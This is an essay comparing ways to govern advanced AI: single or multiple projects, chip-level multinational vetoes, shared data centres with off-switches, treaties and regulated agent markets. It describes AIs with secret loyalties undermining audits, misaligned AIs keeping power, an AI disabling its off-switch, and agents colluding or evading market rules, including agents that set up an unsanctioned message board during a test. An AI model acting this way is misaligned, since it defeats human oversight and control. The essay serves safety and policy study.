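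A single AI project would make such a coup easier. Nobody outside the project would know enough to audit it, and an audit by its own AIs would be worthless if those AIs shared the secret loyalty. With no competitors, the project could keep its best models to itself without losing sales. The government and the army would depend on it. If there were several projects of similar ability, each could use its AIs to monitor the other projects' AIs in the most dangerous settings.

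Davidson and colleagues think a serious risk remains even with several equally capable companies. An army might buy robots from five manufacturers and find that all five had used the same company's AI to design them. Davidson and colleagues want AIs from different projects to design and pilot the robots, and different officers to command them in small groups. A powerful leader might remove these safeguards, but some would be harder to remove, such as limits that a supplier writes into its contract and enforces through its own software.

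Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case rests on reasoning about systems much more capable than today's. If that reasoning is right, the person who attempts the coup may not benefit either. A participant in *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, argues that the coup leader would have to trust his AIs to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control them. Misaligned AIs could then keep the power for themselves.

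### Errors that last, and rivals who strike first

A single authority with good intentions could still be wrong. In 1948 the Soviet government banned the teaching of modern genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genes. Soviet biologists lost more than a decade, but scientists in other countries carried on. The Soviet Union could learn from them after Lysenko lost his influence in the 1960s. If a world authority had made the same mistake, there would have been no other country to learn from.

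A world authority could be democratic, like the world republic that Bostrom counts as a possible singleton, and voters could replace leaders who made mistakes. But this works only if leaders leave office when they lose elections, which depends on soldiers and officials refusing to help them stay. If AIs did those jobs, the authority could last much longer than past dictatorships, because its founders could have each generation of AI pass the same goals to the next.

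Rivals might also go to war to prevent a single authority from forming. In Powell's inequality, the risk of war depends on how much power a declining state expects to lose, and a state that expects a rival to control everything expects to lose all of it. If a patient state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war now and will soon have none, it does better by attacking unless war would destroy at least 30 percent of what is at stake. The prospect of nuclear war would deter most governments from attacking, but not necessarily one that thought it could limit the fighting to data centres.

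Expecting a single winner can also create the race that a single authority is supposed to end. According to Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a developer that expects a single winner does best by trying to win the race and compromising on safety only as much as winning requires. Developers can't see how far ahead their rivals are, so they can't tell how much compromise is needed, and a frightened developer will probably compromise too much.

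### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a more limited merger, in which the West combines its AGI projects while China continues its own. Davidson and Hadshar wrote it before their report on coups, so it isn't independent evidence for that report's conclusions.

A merger would end the race among Western AI projects. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because governments could use regulation to slow several competing projects. A merger would also remove some benefits of competition. Rival companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

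Merging Western AI projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling chips might widen the American lead, and a country that is twelve months ahead can pause for longer without losing its lead than one that is six months ahead. But a large government project could be slow and bureaucratic. China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial moment.

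Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but a more tempting target, so it would face stronger and earlier attacks. The American government could perhaps protect several projects equally well, or require them to protect themselves. Someone would have to make sure that all of them were protected, since thieves can target the weakest.

It is much clearer that the single project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources and fewer critics with the skill to expose it, and the government would work more closely with it. People elsewhere would also get worse access to AI, because no competitor would be trying to sell them something better.

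Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether merging would be good, but guesses that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This guess depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent but says many people put it higher. Someone who put it at 50 percent might reasonably accept more concentration of power in exchange for a small reduction in that risk.

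Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A good single project might do only the basic training and safety testing, then pass its models to many companies to adapt and sell. In a good version with several projects, each might need permission from a central body before training a much more capable model. The leading company might also have to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one, which would limit its lead. In both cases, a single body would control only the most dangerous step.

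### Chips that need several countries' approval

Countries could build this kind of control into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme in which each advanced AI chip comes in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing and can stop it. The processor would accept new rules only if all the member countries, or a large majority, had signed them with their digital keys.

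This would address the commitment problem that makes a rising state's promises hard to believe. If the chips can't run a very large training job without other countries' signatures, the leading country can't use them to break its promise alone. It could go back to making ordinary chips, but that would take time, giving the others a chance to respond.

The countries wouldn't have to use their veto often. It would mainly give those that had fallen behind some leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology, instead of considering an attack. A simple power to switch off one another's chips would be enough for this. A veto that applied only to new kinds of training run would be less disruptive but harder to build.

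No country would accept chips that a rival had secretly designed to fail. Two hostile blocs could each make a checking processor and put both in every device, which would lock itself if the processors disagreed. Other countries could then trust the device without trusting either bloc, provided the blocs weren't working together. This might raise the cost of the security equipment from about 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

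A government could try to defeat the system by corrupting a factory, tampering with finished devices, or hoarding chips without the devices. To catch corrupt factories, inspectors might thoroughly test one device in every thousand. If 1,000 compromised chips were in the supply, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. If there were only one, their chance would be 0.1 percent. Yet one compromised chip might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. The inspections would therefore be much better at exposing a secret training project, which would need many chips, than at preventing a leak.

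Better algorithms could defeat the system even if nobody cheated. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 27,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and their rules would affect more and more ordinary users.

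The chip can measure the size of a calculation, but the danger of a result often depends on how somebody uses it afterwards. A leading country would also give up much of its advantage, so it might promise only to leave other countries' nuclear deterrents alone. That promise would be harder to check, because it covers weapons that nobody has invented yet.

### Shared data centres with shared off-switches

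Tracking chips would be easier if most of them were in a few places. Countries could put their most advanced chips in a handful of monitored data centres under an international organisation, which would develop the strongest AI and let members use it for approved purposes. Only a few factories make the best chips, so inspectors could follow them from the factory to the data centres. The members would no longer have to race one another, and they would all learn about any dangerous new technology at about the same time.

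Shared control has a precedent in heavy industry. In 1952, six European countries, including France and West Germany, put their coal and steel under a common High Authority so that none could secretly prepare for war. A Council of Ministers from the member governments had to approve some of its most important decisions. But the United States was already protecting all six against the Soviet Union, whereas China and the United States have no such protector.

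To keep the organisation from becoming a singleton, its members would be able to vote to switch off the computers. The number of votes required would have to balance the risk of missing a real danger against the risk of stopping harmless work. Suppose there are 20 members, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of recognising a real danger and voting to stop it. If six votes are enough, the members stop the danger 98 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent if 11 are needed. If each member has a 10 percent chance of voting against a harmless project, a six-vote rule stops about one such project in 90.

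But allies don't vote independently, so a bloc of six could close a site to gain an advantage over everyone else. The country where the data centre stands could also send in troops and disconnect the switch. The remaining members would then have to bomb the site or accept the seizure, which would bring back the problems of deterrence by sabotage. Choosing remote sites would reduce deaths from bombing, but not the risk of a wider war.

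A sufficiently capable AI might disable the off-switch. Davidson and colleagues recommend hard-wired off-switches for military robots, so that shutting one down doesn't depend on an AI interpreting an order correctly. The same precaution would make sense for a data centre. But the organisation would have gathered the world's strongest AI in a few buildings, and an undetected flaw there could affect every member.

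### Mutual restraint by treaty

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people should fear both violence from one another when there is no government and violence from a government that nothing restrains. He uses the word "negarchy" for an arrangement in which the members avoid both dangers by restraining one another. In an ordinary balance of power, each state arms itself against the others, whereas states under mutual restraint give up some weapons or freedoms together and build institutions to hold one another to the agreement.

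His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states kept their own militias and the federal army was small, so the central government could not easily have conquered them. Within that government, Congress, the president and the courts limited one another. This system prevented war among the states and dictatorship for more than seventy years, but it also protected slavery. The system ended in a civil war when the states could no longer compromise over slavery.

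An AI treaty might limit the size of training runs, forbid AIs to build their successors without human supervision, and keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons. It would reduce the pressure to race and the danger of a "flash war" between automated systems. Each country would keep its own AI, so no central organisation could seize everything.

Arms control shows how much shared rules depend on inspection. After a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors check the work. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

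Large data centres are about as easy to find as missile bases, but better algorithms and small laboratories are easier to hide, like the biological programme. Inspection alone also doesn't stop a member from leaving. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an agreement based on verification can still be stable if every side wants to verify and can respond in kind when another stops. It would not be stable if one side could gain a decisive lead before the others responded. Voluntary pledges such as the White House Accord are weaker still, since they give no company a right to inspect another.

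### Markets with rules for AI agents

Treaties between governments would barely address the millions of everyday deals that AI agents may make. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents, each with limited skills, that trade and work together. Tests of one agent at a time would then miss the group's dangerous abilities.

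They propose that agents do business in controlled virtual markets, which could be closed off from the real economy or connected to it through limited channels. People would oversee these markets, which would keep auditable records and track each agent's reputation. This is meant to prevent harm that emerges from the agents' dealings with one another, such as collusion or a sudden chain of failures, even if no single agent intends it.

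A market could also make owners pay a deposit, which they lose if their agent is caught cheating. Suppose an agent gains 10 if it cheats without being caught, and the market catches one cheat in ten. The deposit then has to be above 90 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the market caught half of all cheats, a deposit a little above 10 would be enough. Better monitoring therefore allows smaller deposits, which lets small businesses take part.

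Agents might evade these rules by dealing with one another outside the market. OpenAI's agents did something like this in July 2026, when they set up their own message board in a test that was supposed to keep them apart. An owner might also register an agent with a bad record again under a new name, unless the market checked who owned it. The company that ran the market could favour its own agents. Even if everyone obeyed the rules, the rules would not constrain a developer that kept its strongest AI out of the market.

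### Would any of the alternatives last?

In a December 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, criticised what some call "handoverism", the plan to let AIs take charge. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want this but have nothing better to offer. He says the alternatives he has seen are either worse or "severely unstable and would fall apart". The only plan he considers less doomed is not to build superintelligent AI.

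His argument about instability is a serious objection to every arrangement compared here. Competition rewards whoever gives AI more freedom to decide, so each participant has a reason to bend the rules a little. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who observes that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal.

Amodei called "turning over governance to AI" a terrible idea after Axios reported that rival executives were criticising a view they associated with Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that the reasons for rejecting this claim apply equally to rule by AI. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which AI could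 do more or less alone. He also wants possible limits on AI that builds its own successors.

This explains why people should stay in control, but not what would stop a competitor from handing control over anyway. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has been consistent and wonders what democratic control would mean in practice.

Barak wants people to use AI to monitor AI, and to keep well-behaved systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones can't endanger the world. He admits this won't work on the current path because AI is improving too quickly. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Chips that need several countries' approval are one possible way, although better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap.

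A temporary arrangement might still be worth having. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. Ten years of slower progress could be very valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control AI, but much less valuable if governments and companies spent them preparing to race as soon as the agreement ended.

Mowshowitz would prefer a worldwide decision not to build superintelligence, but this would face many of the same difficulties. Secret laboratories, better algorithms and countries that refused to join could all undermine it. One advantage over the other schemes is that inspectors would only have to look for forbidden projects, and nobody would have to decide who controlled a permitted one. But it would still need chip tracking, inspections and some way to punish cheats, and a government that suspected a rival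 of cheating would be tempted to start its own project.
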